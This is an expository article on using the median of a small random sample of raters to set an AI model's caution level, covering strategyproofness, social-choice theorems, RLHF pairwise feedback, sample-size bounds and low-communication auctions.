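# Estimating the median of human preferences for AI behaviour from a small random sample of raters

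## The question and the ideas it rests on

Companies that build AI systems decide much of how those systems behave by asking people, but they can ask only some of the people affected. Suppose a developer must set how cautious a language model is on a scale from 0, where it answers almost anything, to 127, where it refuses every request that carries even a slight risk. The developer can ship only one setting to ten million people, who disagree about what it should be. How many of them does the developer have to ask, and how much does each of them have to say?

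The question belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to reach good collective decisions from what people choose to report about themselves. A *rater* is a person who gives feedback on AI behaviour, and a rater's *ideal point* is the setting they like best. Preferences are *single-peaked* if a rater likes settings less the further they lie from the ideal point on either side. For example, someone with an ideal point of 50 likes 60 better than 70 and 40 better than 30. This definition does not determine how that person ranks 40 against 60. The *social cost* of a setting is the sum of the distances between it and everyone's ideal points. A setting's *approximation ratio* is its social cost divided by the lowest social cost that any setting could achieve. A ratio of 1 means the setting achieves that minimum, and a ratio of 1.05, or 1 + ε with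 ε = 0.05, means the total distance is 5% greater than the minimum.

A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The scale has 128 settings, which is 2 to the power 7, so a rater can state an ideal point exactly with 7 bits. The first question is whether the point is above 63. If it is, the second is whether it is above 95, and each further question halves the remaining settings again.

### The median of five answers

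Suppose there are only five people, with ideal points at 20, 35, 50, 90 and 110. The median, the middle value, is 50, and the social cost there is 30 + 15 + 0 + 40 + 60 = 145. The mean is 61, where the social cost is 156, so its approximation ratio is 156/145, or about 1.08.

No setting gives a total distance below 145. We can show this by pairing the lowest ideal point with the highest and working inwards. The people at 20 and 110 are 90 apart, so their distances from any setting add up to at least 90. For the people at 35 and 90, the distances add up to at least 55. The fifth person's distance is at least zero, so the total is at least 145. The median, 50, reaches this minimum because it lies between the two points in each pair and exactly on the fifth person's ideal point. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) uses the same pairing for any number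 of people. With an even number, every setting between the two middle ideal points does equally well.

Now let the raters try to steer the result. Here is what happens when one of the five misreports and the other four stay honest:

| Who misreports | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 61 |
| Rater at 110 reports 127 | 50 | 64.4 |
| Rater at 90 reports 127 | 50 | 68.4 |
| Rater at 90 reports 40 | 40 | 51 |
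| Rater at 50 reports 0 | 35 | 51 |

When the outcome is the mean, raters can gain by exaggerating. The rater at 90 can move the outcome seven points closer by reporting 127, and the rater at 50 can bring it down to 51 by reporting 0. When the outcome is the median, the same tactic either changes nothing or moves the outcome away from the rater's ideal point. A rater whose ideal point is above the median can shift it only by reporting a number below it, which moves the outcome further away. The rater at the median already gets their ideal outcome.

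A rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do, is *strategyproof*. The median goes one better, as *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) notes in surveying the field: no group of people can coordinate false reports so that all of them gain. ("Facility location" is the literature's name for this kind of problem, because the textbook case is where along a street to put a library.)

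The median is optimal when the aim is to minimise the sum of plain distances, but other aims can favour a different setting. A developer who cared only about the unhappiest rater would choose 65, halfway between 20 and 110, where nobody is more than 45 away. The median leaves someone 60 away, and on this measure it can be up to twice as bad as the best setting. If the developer instead uses the square root of the sum of squared distances, the median can be up to √2, or about 1.41, times as bad as the best setting. Under either measure, no strategyproof rule that works without chance can guarantee a better ratio.

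Adding distances also makes the substantial assumption that one step on the scale matters equally to everyone. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded the modern theory of collective choice, held that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". The assumption is needed to show that the median minimises social cost, but not that it resists manipulation.

### Black, Moulin and an impossibility theorem

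The political argument for the median came before the strategic one. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that when a committee's preferences are single-peaked, the median ideal point beats every other option in a straight majority vote. The example shows why, since 50 beats 40 with the votes of the raters at 50, 90 and 110, and beats 60 with the votes of those at 20, 35 and 50. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, points out that Black was thinking mainly of numerical quantities, such as a school-leaving age, and assumed that members vote sincerely. That assumption was safe because no member or group of members could get a better result by voting otherwise.

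That is unusual for a voting rule. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example of what normally happens. Three people vote for one option each, the option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. The first voter picks a and the second picks b. The third likes c best, then b, then a. If the third voter honestly votes for c, all three options tie and a, their least favourite, wins. They do better by voting for b, which then wins with two votes.

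Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no serious voting system without an element of chance is strategyproof, and Mark Satterthwaite published the same result in 1975. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the result covers any rule that accepts every logically possible ranking from every voter, always names a single winner, and has at least three options that can win. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed person always gets their way.

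The theorem does not apply to the caution setting if preferences are single-peaked, because it requires that voters be free to rank the options in any order. Single-peakedness excludes some rankings, such as one that puts 20 first, 110 second and 50 last. Without that restriction the theorem would be an obstacle, since the setting has 128 options and needs one winner, and no developer would openly make one user the dictator. Randomness alone would not remove the obstacle. Conitzer and Walsh cite a 1977 theorem of Gibbard's under which a strategyproof rule for unrestricted preferences can use chance only to choose among very crude rules, each of which either uses only one voter's ranking or limits the outcome to two options. A developer who takes the median of a random sample therefore still relies on single-peakedness.

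Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, then showed that under this restriction the median is close to the only choice. Suppose each person reports just an ideal point, and the rule must treat everyone alike, be strategyproof, and never pick a setting when everyone would prefer another. Every rule that meets these conditions is a median, possibly with some fixed ballots added, fewer than there are voters. The mean is not one of these rules. The fixed ballots give the developer a legitimate way to shift the result. With the five raters above, a developer who wants to lean towards caution could add one fixed ballot at 0 and three at 127. The median of the nine numbers is 90 instead of 50, and still nobody can gain by lying.

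How much this helps depends on whether people's preferences are single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh say that a designer cannot make preferences single-peaked when they are not, and that discarding ballots that break the pattern only forces those voters to misreport.

### More than one scale

People care about more than caution in a model. Suppose the developer must also set how detailed the answers are, again from 0 to 127, and that three raters have ideal points (10, 100), (60, 20) and (100, 60), with caution first. The simplest extension is to take the median on each scale separately, which Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2022), in *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms*, call the *generalized median*. Here it is (60, 60), a combination that none of the three raters would have chosen. (Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked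 preferences*, uses the same name for a different concept, Moulin's medians with fixed ballots.)

It is nonetheless the best one if people's distance from the outcome is measured by *ℓ1 distance*, which adds up the differences on each scale. The first rater is 50 + 40 = 90 away from (60, 60) and the other two are 40 away each, for a social cost of 170. With d scales, the social cost splits into d separate sums, one per scale, and the ordinary median minimizes each. The strategic argument also applies to each scale separately, since a rater's report on detail does not affect the caution setting.

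Black's majority argument for the median does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) observe in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. They prove a weaker result about the *mean* instead. Under certain conditions on how opinions are spread, the option that the mean voter likes best cannot lose if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. Moulin also left the two-dimensional case open, remarking that single-peakedness has no direct extension there. On several scales, the case for the median therefore rests on ℓ1 distance rather than majority rule.

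### What developers do now

The standard way to train AI on human preferences is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward fitted to human judgments. Developers rarely ask people for a number on a scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, which starts from a language model that has already learned from example answers. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, a function r that gives each response a score, so that the scores predict the choices as well as possible. The link between scores and choices is usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a two-point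 lead means a chance of about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a common truth, but under ideal conditions the fitted scores actually rank responses by the share of comparisons they win. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) covers newer variants that replace human labels with AI feedback or automatically verifiable rewards, but it also bases its account on pairwise choices.

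A single RLHF label is one bit, the smallest answer a rater can give. It records which of two particular responses the rater prefers, but it does not show where on the caution scale the rater would like the model to be.

### Fewer people and fewer bits

If a population has n people and it takes k bits to state one value in full, asking everyone for a complete ideal point takes n × k bits, or 70 million in the developer's case. There are two separate ways to reduce this number.

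One option is to ask fewer people. If the developer draws c = 1,000 raters at random and collects 7 bits from each, the total falls to 7,000 bits. This introduces error, because the sample's median will usually differ from the population's. The extreme version, called random dictatorship, is to draw a single person and adopt that person's ideal point. It is strategyproof, and its expected social cost is never more than 2 − 2/n times the minimum. With the five raters above, its expected social cost is 188, compared with 145 for the median, a ratio of about 1.3. Asking one person therefore gets the developer within a factor of two of the minimum in expectation, and the remaining question is how many more people are needed to get within a few per cent.

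The other way is to ask less of each person. One bit from each of ten million people is still ten million bits, but everyone is included and nobody has to work out an exact number. Anagnostides and colleagues give several reasons to want this: stating a full preference takes mental effort, people may be reluctant to disclose it, and collecting less protects privacy better. Asking for less doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the questions are well chosen.

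Anagnostides and colleagues prove one result about asking fewer people and another about collecting fewer bits from each person. The first shows that when the population is large, the median of a random sample has an expected social cost within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, with a sample size that depends only on ε, not on n. Everyone in the sample still reports a full ideal point. The second shows that a seller in an auction can find the highest bidder and the correct price with little more than one bit per bidder on average, instead of the k bits in a sealed bid, though every bidder still takes part. Anagnostides and colleagues don't apply either result to training AI models, and mention AI only in their opening sentence, as one of the fields in which learning people's preferences efficiently matters.

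## Why a fixed-size sample is enough for the median

Suppose that 51% of the ten million people want the caution setting at 0 and the other 49% want it at 127, so the true median is 0. A random sample of 101 people has a majority for 127 about 42% of the time, and a developer who uses that sample's median ships the opposite extreme. A bigger sample would make this error less likely, but no fixed size is large enough for every population, because the split could always be closer to even.

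Yet at 127 the total distance is only 51/49, or about 1.04, times the minimum, because almost as many people wanted 127 as wanted 0. Anagnostides and colleagues build their proof on this fact. They bound the total distance for an outcome by the number of people who lie between it and the median, however far apart the two are. Then they show that few people usually lie between a random sample's median and the true median.

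### What a misplaced median costs

The *rank error* of an outcome, written γ, is the share of the population whose ideal points lie between the outcome and the true median. If several people share an ideal point, we line them up in any order and count places in the line. In the example, an outcome of 127 has a rank error of 1%, because the median person stands at the 50% mark of the line and the first person who wants 127 stands at the 51% mark.

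Now start at the median and move the outcome a distance D to the right, past a share γ of the population. Everyone in the left half ends up D further away. The people beyond the new outcome, a share 1/2 − γ, end up D closer. Those in between may gain or lose, but none of them loses more than D. The total distance therefore grows by at most

(1/2 + γ) × nD − (1/2 − γ) × nD = 2γnD.

The minimum cannot be tiny compared with this. The people beyond the new outcome were all at least D away from the median, so the social cost there was already at least (1/2 − γ) × nD. When we divide the increase by the minimum, both n and D cancel:

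approximation ratio ≤ 1 + 2γ / (1/2 − γ) = 1 + 4γ / (1 − 2γ).

A rank error of 1% thus adds at most 4% to the social cost. An error of 5% adds at most 22%, one of 10% adds at most 50%, and one of 25% can triple the cost.

The bound is exact when the population forms two tight clusters. If 60% of people are at 0 and 40% are at 1, the median is 0. People's average distance from the outcome is 0.4 if the outcome is 0 and 0.6 if it is 1, a ratio of 1.5. Choosing 1 gives a rank error of 10%, for which the formula also gives 1 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.5. The derivation loses nothing here because everyone passed over in moving from the median to 1 is at the median and ends up the full distance D further from the outcome, while everyone beyond them is exactly at the new outcome.

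Most populations are less extreme. If ideal points are spread evenly along the scale, the ratio is 1 + 4γ², so a rank error of 10% adds only 4%. A small rank error then moves the outcome only slightly, which matters little to any rater. Two clusters with a gap between them are the bad case, because a small rank error can move the outcome across the whole gap.

Anagnostides and colleagues also point out that corrupting a fixed number of reports in a large population increases the social cost only negligibly. The median's value may change a lot, but its rank among the reports shifts by only a few places.

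### Where the median of a sample falls

How large a rank error should we expect from a sample? Take c = 2ρ + 1 raters, so that the middle one has ρ others on each side. The five raters of the previous section, with ideal points at 20, 35, 50, 90 and 110, make a case small enough to count. There are ten ways to choose three of them. The rater at 50 is the median of four of these samples, because one companion must come from the two raters below and the other from the two above. The rater at 35 is the median of three samples, with one possible companion below and three above, and the same holds for the rater at 90. The two raters at the ends are never the median. The expected social cost is therefore

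0.4 × 145 + 0.3 × 160 + 0.3 × 185 = 161.5,

which is 1.11 times the minimum. Drawing a single rater gave a ratio of 1.3.

The same counting works for any population. Let it have 2κ + 1 people, and number them by their distance in places from the median, so that i runs from −κ to κ. Person i is the sample's median if ρ of the other members come from the κ + i people below and ρ from the κ − i people above. The number of such samples is the number of ways to choose ρ people out of κ + i, multiplied by the number of ways to choose ρ out of κ − i. When the population is much larger than the sample, the number of ways to choose ρ people out of N is close to N to the power ρ, divided by a constant. The product is then proportional to

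((κ + i)(κ − i))^ρ = (κ² − i²)^ρ.

The *normalized rank* t = i/κ is 0 at the median and ±1 at the two ends of the line. The chance that the sample's median falls near t is proportional to (1 − t²)^ρ. Half of the population lies between t = 0 and t = 1, so the rank error γ is |t|/2.

With one rater, ρ is 0 and every rank is equally likely. With three raters, the curve is a parabola, and with 101 it is a narrow bump around zero. The standard deviation of t is 1/√(c + 2), which does not depend on the population size n. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the typical rank error.

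Strictly, that result describes the limit as the population size n grows, but Anagnostides and colleagues calculated how quickly the error approaches that limit. A sample of 101 has an average rank error of 2.8% when drawn from 201 people, 3.7% from 1,001 and 3.9% from 10,001. The limit is also 3.9% to one decimal place. The error is slightly smaller for small populations because the sample covers a larger share of them. Beyond a few thousand people the difference is too small to matter, so a developer with ten million users needs no more raters than one with ten thousand.

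### From rank error to expected cost

In terms of t, the bound on the ratio is 1 + 2|t|/(1 − |t|), which we average over the possible positions of the sample's median. Extreme draws are rare enough that this average stays finite, even though the bound goes to infinity as |t| approaches 1. This is because 1 − t² equals (1 − |t|)(1 + |t|), so one factor of 1 − t² in the density cancels the denominator. The average excess over 1 is therefore at most 4C/ρ, where C is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Since C grows like √ρ, the excess shrinks like 1/√ρ.

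This gives the main theorem, which is that bringing the expected ratio down to 1 + ε requires a sample of Θ(1/ε²) raters, a number proportional to 1/ε² up to a constant factor. Halving ε requires four times as many raters.

The constant affects how many raters a developer has to pay, and the proof uses a larger one than necessary. Calculated exactly, the bound averages an excess of 18% for 101 raters and 5% for 1,001. Both figures are too pessimistic because the bound assumes the worst possible population separately for each sample, while a real population stays the same whichever sample the developer draws.

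If 60% of people are at 0 and 40% are at 1, a single random rater picks the right side with probability 0.6. The rater picks the wrong side with probability 0.4, which gives 1.5 times the minimum, so the expected ratio is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. With 101 raters, the wrong side gets a majority about 2% of the time, and the expected ratio falls to about 1.01. The table shows the expected ratio for other splits and sample sizes.

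| Split | Ratio if the wrong side wins | 1 rater | 11 raters | 101 raters | 1,001 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 9.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60/40 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 54/46 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 51/49 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

With 101 raters, the expected excess is largest when the population is split about 54/46, and it is still under 4%. It is smaller at other splits because the mistakes that add more to it, in a more lopsided population, are very rare, and the frequent mistakes in a more even population add almost nothing.

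A population with many different ideal points can't do worse than the worst of these, and the reason comes from a paper on committees. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) considers a population that faces a series of yes-or-no issues. A random committee decides each issue by majority vote, and a person's cost is the number of issues on which they disagree with the result. The caution scale fits this description because each ideal point is equivalent to the answers to 127 yes-or-no questions, from "is it above 0?" to "is it above 126?". Someone whose ideal point is 50 disagrees with an outcome of 60 on ten of these questions, which is the distance between the two points. The median of an odd-sized sample is the setting that matches the sample's majority on every question.

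On any single question the population splits into two clusters, as in the table. The total cost is the sum of the costs on each question, and a ratio of two sums can't exceed the largest ratio between their corresponding terms. So any population's expected ratio is no worse than the worst two-cluster population's.

Meir and colleagues calculate that this worst case is 2 for one person and about 1.316 for three people, where it occurs at a split of roughly 77/23. For a committee of any size c, they prove an upper bound of 1 + 3.64/√c that holds for every population size. The bound shrinks at the right rate, but the excess it allows is about ten times too large for large samples, where a normal approximation puts the worst excess near 0.34/√c. By that estimate, about 17 raters are enough for an expected excess of 10%, about 57 for 5%, and about 1,200 for 1%.

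Meir and colleagues prove that no rule in a broad family of committee rules has a better worst case than simple majority voting by a uniformly random committee, so no rule in that family improves on the 1/√c. The family includes rules that use the distance between every pair of people. Giving more weight to committee members who resemble many others helps a great deal when there is only one issue, but with many issues it can do harm, leaving a ratio of at least 9/8 however large the committee is.

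They also qualify the phrase "however large the population". A fixed sample size keeps the *ratio* fixed, but 1% of the total distance is more for ten million people than for ten thousand. If each extra rater has a fixed cost, in the same units as people's dissatisfaction, the committee size that minimizes the combined cost grows in proportion to n to the power 2/3. A developer with ten times the users would then ask between four and five times as many people. The extra raters aren't needed for a given percentage accuracy, but they may still reduce total dissatisfaction by more than they cost.

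### Several scales at once

Adding scales doesn't worsen the expected ratio, because ℓ1 distance is the sum of the distances on each scale. If the expected average distance from people's preferences on each scale is at most 1 + ε times the minimum for that scale, then the expected total across scales is at most 1 + ε times the minimum total. The same c raters can report on every scale, even if their answers on caution and on detail are closely related, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations whether or not its parts are independent.

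This result depends on using ℓ1 distance. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) studies a random panel that picks the point with the smallest total distance to its own members. It shows that in a space of d dimensions, under any of the usual ways of measuring distance, a panel of order (d/ε²) × log(1/ε) people gives an expected ratio of 1 + ε. It also proves that the panel must grow in proportion to d when distance is the largest difference on any one scale. Under that distance, the scales can't be settled one at a time. The same is true of straight-line distance, and on some networks a sample does almost no better than a single random person. Both cases come up later among the problems of geometry.

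The expected sum can be good even when the result on one scale is poor. If there are 100 scales and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its minimum cost by more than 10%, then on average five of them will. A developer who wants every scale to come out well needs a guarantee about the particular sample drawn, and for that guarantee the number of scales does matter, though only slightly.

### A guarantee for a single draw

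The developer draws only one sample, so a guarantee about the average over many samples is not enough. How many raters does it take to be 95% sure that the ratio is at most 1.1, whatever the population looks like?

Turning the rank-error bound around, an excess of ε allows a rank error of ε/(4 + 2ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 2.38%. The sample's median can lie further than that to the right only if at least half of the sample comes from the rightmost 47.62% of the population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample's average strays from the population's, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−2cγ²). The same holds on the left, so the chance of failure, written δ, is at most 2e^(−2cγ²). Solving for c gives

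c ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2γ²).

With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.0238, the required sample is about 3,250 raters. For an excess of 1%, it is about 300,000. Covering d scales at once requires dividing the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among them, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2d/δ).

| Permitted excess | On average over draws, any number of scales | In 95% of draws, one scale | In 95% of draws, on each of ten scales |
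|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 3,250 | 5,300 |
| 5% | 57 | 12,400 | 20,100 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 298,000 | 484,000 |

The gap between the second and third columns is very large, and only a small part of it comes from slack in Hoeffding's inequality. Using the limiting distribution of the rank instead reduces the number of raters from 3,250 to about 1,700. Most of the gap comes from comparing an average with a 95% guarantee. The average includes all the draws that land on the right side and add no extra loss, while the guarantee has to cover an unusually bad draw and assumes the population in which such a draw does the most harm.

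For an evenly spread population, the ratio is 1 + 4γ², so an excess of 10% allows a rank error of nearly 16%, and 74 raters give the 95% guarantee. A developer who has good reason to think that opinion has no gap in the middle can therefore use a much smaller sample than one who fears that the population is split into two opposed camps and wants the same guarantee.

Anagnostides and colleagues state their high-probability result with a sample size of Θ(1/(εδ)²), which greatly overstates how many raters are needed for high confidence. They derive it from Markov's inequality, which uses only the average size of the rank error, not how quickly its distribution falls away. To cut the chance of failure, δ, from 5% to 0.1%, the sample must grow 2,500 times under the 1/δ² formula but only roughly double under the logarithmic one. The logarithmic formula is right, as Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge.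 Higher moments would give a tighter bound, and (1 − t²)^ρ never exceeds e^(−ρt²), so the tails shrink as fast as those of a bell curve.

*Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) gives an earlier guarantee of the same kind. It writes each rule as a tree of comparisons between reports, so that participants can check the rule for themselves. The full median needs a tree that grows exponentially with the number of people, and a tree of manageable size that uses no randomness can have a ratio to the minimum of order n/log n. With randomness, manageable trees get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and nobody can gain by lying even if they know the outcome of the random choices. Nobody can gain by lying to the median of a random sample either, even if they know who was drawn, because it is then the median of a fixed group and people outside the group have no influence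 on it.

According to Anagnostides and colleagues, a lemma of Brânzei and Procaccia also gives a more elementary bound on the rank of a sample's median, but only with high probability, not in expectation. A bound in expectation is harder to prove because a rare sample might give a result very far from what most people want. Suppose that 51 of the ten million people want 127 and all the others want 0. If a sample of 101 happened to contain all 51, its median would be 127, and the total distance from people's preferences would be almost 200,000 times the minimum. The probability of such a draw is negligible, but a proof about expectations has to show that it is small enough to offset the large distance. The cancellation of 1 − |t| shows this on the line. Brustle and colleagues show it for distances in general, by proving that the chance of an outcome far from the best one falls exponentially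 with the size of the panel.

The same result also limits how far the panel's choice is likely to be from the median. A panel of 51 people has at least a 95% chance of choosing a point no more than three times as far from the median as the average person is. If the average person is 10 steps away, the panel will probably land within 30 steps. No panel size brings the factor down to two for every population. In the almost even split between 0 and 127 from the start of this section, the average person is just under half the scale away from the median, and the wrong answer is the whole scale away. Two developers who each polled a thousand people from that population could easily ship opposite settings, and both settings would have close to the minimum social cost.

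### Predicting a winner is a harder task

Predicting the winner of an election from a random sample of votes is an older and very similar problem. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2015) studies how many votes one must sample to name the winner with probability 1 − δ. Under plurality, where the candidate with the most votes wins, the sample size is of order (1/ε²) × log(1/δ), regardless of the number of voters or candidates. Under the Borda rule, where a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below them, the sample must also grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

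In these results, however, ε is the *margin of victory* rather than a permitted error. It is the share of votes that would have to change before somebody else won, and the pollster has to assume in advance that the margin is at least ε. If a single vote decides the election, the pollster has to count every vote. With a 51/49 split, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 15,000 votes to name the winner with 95% confidence. With a 50.1/49.9 split, it gives about 1.5 million.

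The median result needs no such assumption because it allows the social cost to be slightly above the minimum. When two outcomes are harder to tell apart, confusing them does less harm. For example, choosing the wrong side of a 50.1/49.9 split adds only 0.4% to the social cost, so the sample doesn't need to show which side is ahead.

Anagnostides and colleagues apply the same reasoning to plurality voting. In the simplest case, each voter values one candidate at 1 and the rest at 0. They show that a sample is then enough to identify a candidate whose total value is at least 1 − ε times the highest, without any assumption about the margin. For q candidates and confidence 1 − δ, their bound on the sample size is 2q² × ln(2q/δ)/ε². With three candidates, a 10% loss and 95% confidence, that is about 8,600 votes.

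The required sample size doesn't depend on the population size even when people and options don't lie on a line. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) assume only that people and options have some consistent set of distances between them and that the panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its members. With q options, a uniformly random panel of order ln(q/ε)/ε² achieves an expected ratio of 1 + ε, and they prove that no way of choosing panels can achieve this with a smaller order of magnitude. The required panel size therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of options. On a line it doesn't depend on the number of options, so 128 caution settings need no more raters than two settings do.

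In their more general setting, Caragiannis and colleagues assume that the panel finds the best option for its members, which requires honest information about distances. On a line, that option is the median of the members' ideal points, so the panel needs only those points, and members have no reason to misreport them.

Lu and Boutilier's *Vote Elicitation with Probabilistic Preference Models* uses sampling to shorten the ballot, not to reduce the number of voters. It draws samples of complete sets of rankings to work out how many of their top choices each voter should have to list.

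### When there is more than one outcome

A developer might avoid the conflict by shipping two caution settings and letting each person use whichever suits them better. Each person's dissatisfaction is then the distance from their preferred setting to the nearer of the two. The guarantee on the ratio that sampling gives for a single setting fails completely in this case.

Suppose 99% of people have an ideal point of 20 and 1% have an ideal point of 120. Two settings, at 20 and 120, bring the social cost to zero. A random sample of 100 people misses the small group with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The developer then sees a hundred identical answers and has no reason to put the second setting at 120. If the developer puts it anywhere else, the social cost is positive while the minimum is zero, so the ratio of the two has no bound.

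Anagnostides and colleagues prove this for rules that place the settings at fixed percentiles of the reports, a family that includes the median. In their example, each of two groups is almost unanimous, and the distance between the groups grows without limit. Enlarging the sample, even to a fixed fraction of the whole population, doesn't solve the problem, because there is still a tiny probability of missing one group, and a large enough distance makes that probability matter. Brustle and colleagues show that no rule of any kind can guarantee a finite ratio in all cases if the sample leaves out even one person.

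Missing the small group does no such damage when there is only one setting. The best single setting in this example is 20, which already leaves the 1% at a distance of 100. Their dissatisfaction is part of the minimum, so a sample that misses them still leads to the choice of 20 and a ratio of exactly 1. With two settings, the minimum is reached by giving the small group what it wants, so the sample has to include some of its members.

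The problem is smaller if the developer measures the extra cost in steps on the scale rather than as a ratio. In the example, leaving out the small group adds an average of one step per person. For a scale of fixed length, Brustle and colleagues show that a panel of order 1/ε² keeps the expected extra cost per person below a fraction ε of that length, however many settings the developer ships. Anagnostides and colleagues say that an additive guarantee also fails, but they are considering a line with no ends, where a small group can be arbitrarily far away. The caution scale stops at 127, so the result from Brustle and colleagues applies to it.

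An average of one step per person is still 100 steps for each member of a 1% group that the sample missed. If the developer offers several settings to serve such groups, the chance of finding them matters more. The developer needs 299 raters for a 95% chance of drawing at least one member of a 1% group, and 2,995 raters for a group of one in a thousand.

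## How many bits an auction needs from each bidder

A sample large enough to include someone from a group that makes up one in a thousand people will still miss most individuals, and a single individual decides the result of an auction. A seller who wants an item to go to whoever values it most therefore can't leave anyone out. The seller can still save a lot of communication, because most bidders are far from winning and can show this without giving an exact value.

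Suppose there is one item and n bidders. A bidder's *value* is the most they would pay, and it takes k bits to write one value in full. In a *second-price auction*, everyone sends a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If someone with a value of 50 bids 60, the result changes only if the best rival bid is between 50 and 60, and then they pay more than the item is worth to them. If they bid 40, the only possible change is that they lose an item they could have won at a profit. Bidders can do no better than to bid their value, which takes k bits each, so the auction takes nk bits.

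In an *English auction*, the seller raises the price step by step, and at each step the remaining bidders say whether they are still in. The result is the same, but the seller may have to go through all 2^k prices, which takes up to n × 2^k bits.

In one example, five bidders have values of 20, 35, 50, 90 and 110 on a scale from 0 to 127, so k is 7. Sealed bids take 35 bits in total, and the bidder at 110 wins and pays 90. If the price rises from 1 in steps of one, the English auction takes 290 answers to reach the same result.

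Both are far above the minimum. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that any method certain to find the highest bidder needs at least n bits, because a bidder who has sent nothing could have the highest value.

### Halving the price range

One way to get closer to n bits is to start in the middle of the scale. In the *bisection auction*, the seller asks everyone whether they would pay 64. In the example, the bidders at 90 and 110 say yes. Two yeses mean that the second-highest value is at least 64, so the other three bidders drop out and the price goes up to 96. Now only the bidder at 110 says yes, and has won. The bidder at 90 has lost but must answer five more questions, at 80, 88, 92, 90 and 91, to settle the price. The total is 12 bits instead of 35. (If nobody says yes at some price, nobody drops out and the price comes down.)

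Grigorieva, Herings and colleagues (2005), in *The communication complexity of private value single-item auctions*, compared the three formats and found that bisection needs the least data. If values are uniform over the scale, the working-paper version gives an expected total of at most 2n + k bits. The 2n term arises because about half of the bidders drop out in each round, so the number of answers is roughly n + n/2 + n/4 and so on.

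This depends on where the values lie. If every value is in the bottom quarter of the scale, the first two questions eliminate nobody. In *On The Fastest Vickrey Algorithm*, Grigorieva, Herings and colleagues (2007) consider all methods that read bidders' values one binary digit at a time and must find everyone who ties for first place. For every such method, some set of values forces the seller to read all nk digits. With two bidders, however, bisection finishes within any given number of questions at least as often as any other such method.

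### Letting a sample choose the price

If the seller knew how values were distributed, they could open with a price that only 1% of bidders would pay, so the other 99% would drop out after sending one bit. Anagnostides and colleagues get nearly the same effect without prior knowledge by using a random sample of bidders to set the price.

The seller draws c bidders, collects their full values and works out who would win a second-price auction among them and at what price. The seller announces that price and asks everyone outside the sample a *threshold question*, which asks whether their value is above a given number. Those who say no drop out, as does everyone in the sample except its highest bidder. The seller repeats this with a new sample of the remaining bidders until no more than c are left, who then send sealed bids. If only one is left, that bidder wins and pays the last price announced.

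The procedure always gives the same result as a full second-price auction, and chance affects only how many bits it takes. Two bidders in the sample have values at or above the announced price, so a bidder who drops out can at best tie for second place, in which case the announced price already equals their value.

When all bidders are ranked by value, the c sampled bidders divide the ranking into c + 1 stretches of equal average length. Two of these stretches lie above the sample's second-highest value, so the expected share of bidders who stay in is about 2/(c + 1). Anagnostides and colleagues call this share the *inclusion rate*. For a sample of 100 it is just under 2%, whatever the bidders' values are.

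With a million bidders, 32-bit values and samples of 100, a typical auction goes like this:

| Stage | Bidders still in | Bits from full values | One-bit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 999,900 |
| Second round | 19,800 | 3,200 | 19,700 |
| Third round | 392 | 3,200 | 292 |
| Final sealed bids | 8 | 256 | 0 |

The auction needs about 1.03 million bits in total, or 1.03 per bidder, compared with 32 per bidder for sealed bids. About 98% of bidders reveal a single bit, while the few who come close to winning reveal their whole value.

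A larger sample leaves fewer bidders in after each round but requires more full values. In this example, samples of 10 would take 1.22 bits per bidder and samples of 1,000 would take 1.06. In general, Anagnostides and colleagues bound the expected total by about (1 + ε)n + ck × log n, where the sample size c is of order 1/ε². For fixed k and ε, the second term becomes negligible relative to the first as n grows. They concede that 1/ε² is crude. If the number of remaining bidders shrinks by the average inclusion rate each round, the threshold questions take about (c + 1)/(c − 1) bits per bidder. That is roughly 2/c more than one bit, so a sample of order 1/ε should be enough.

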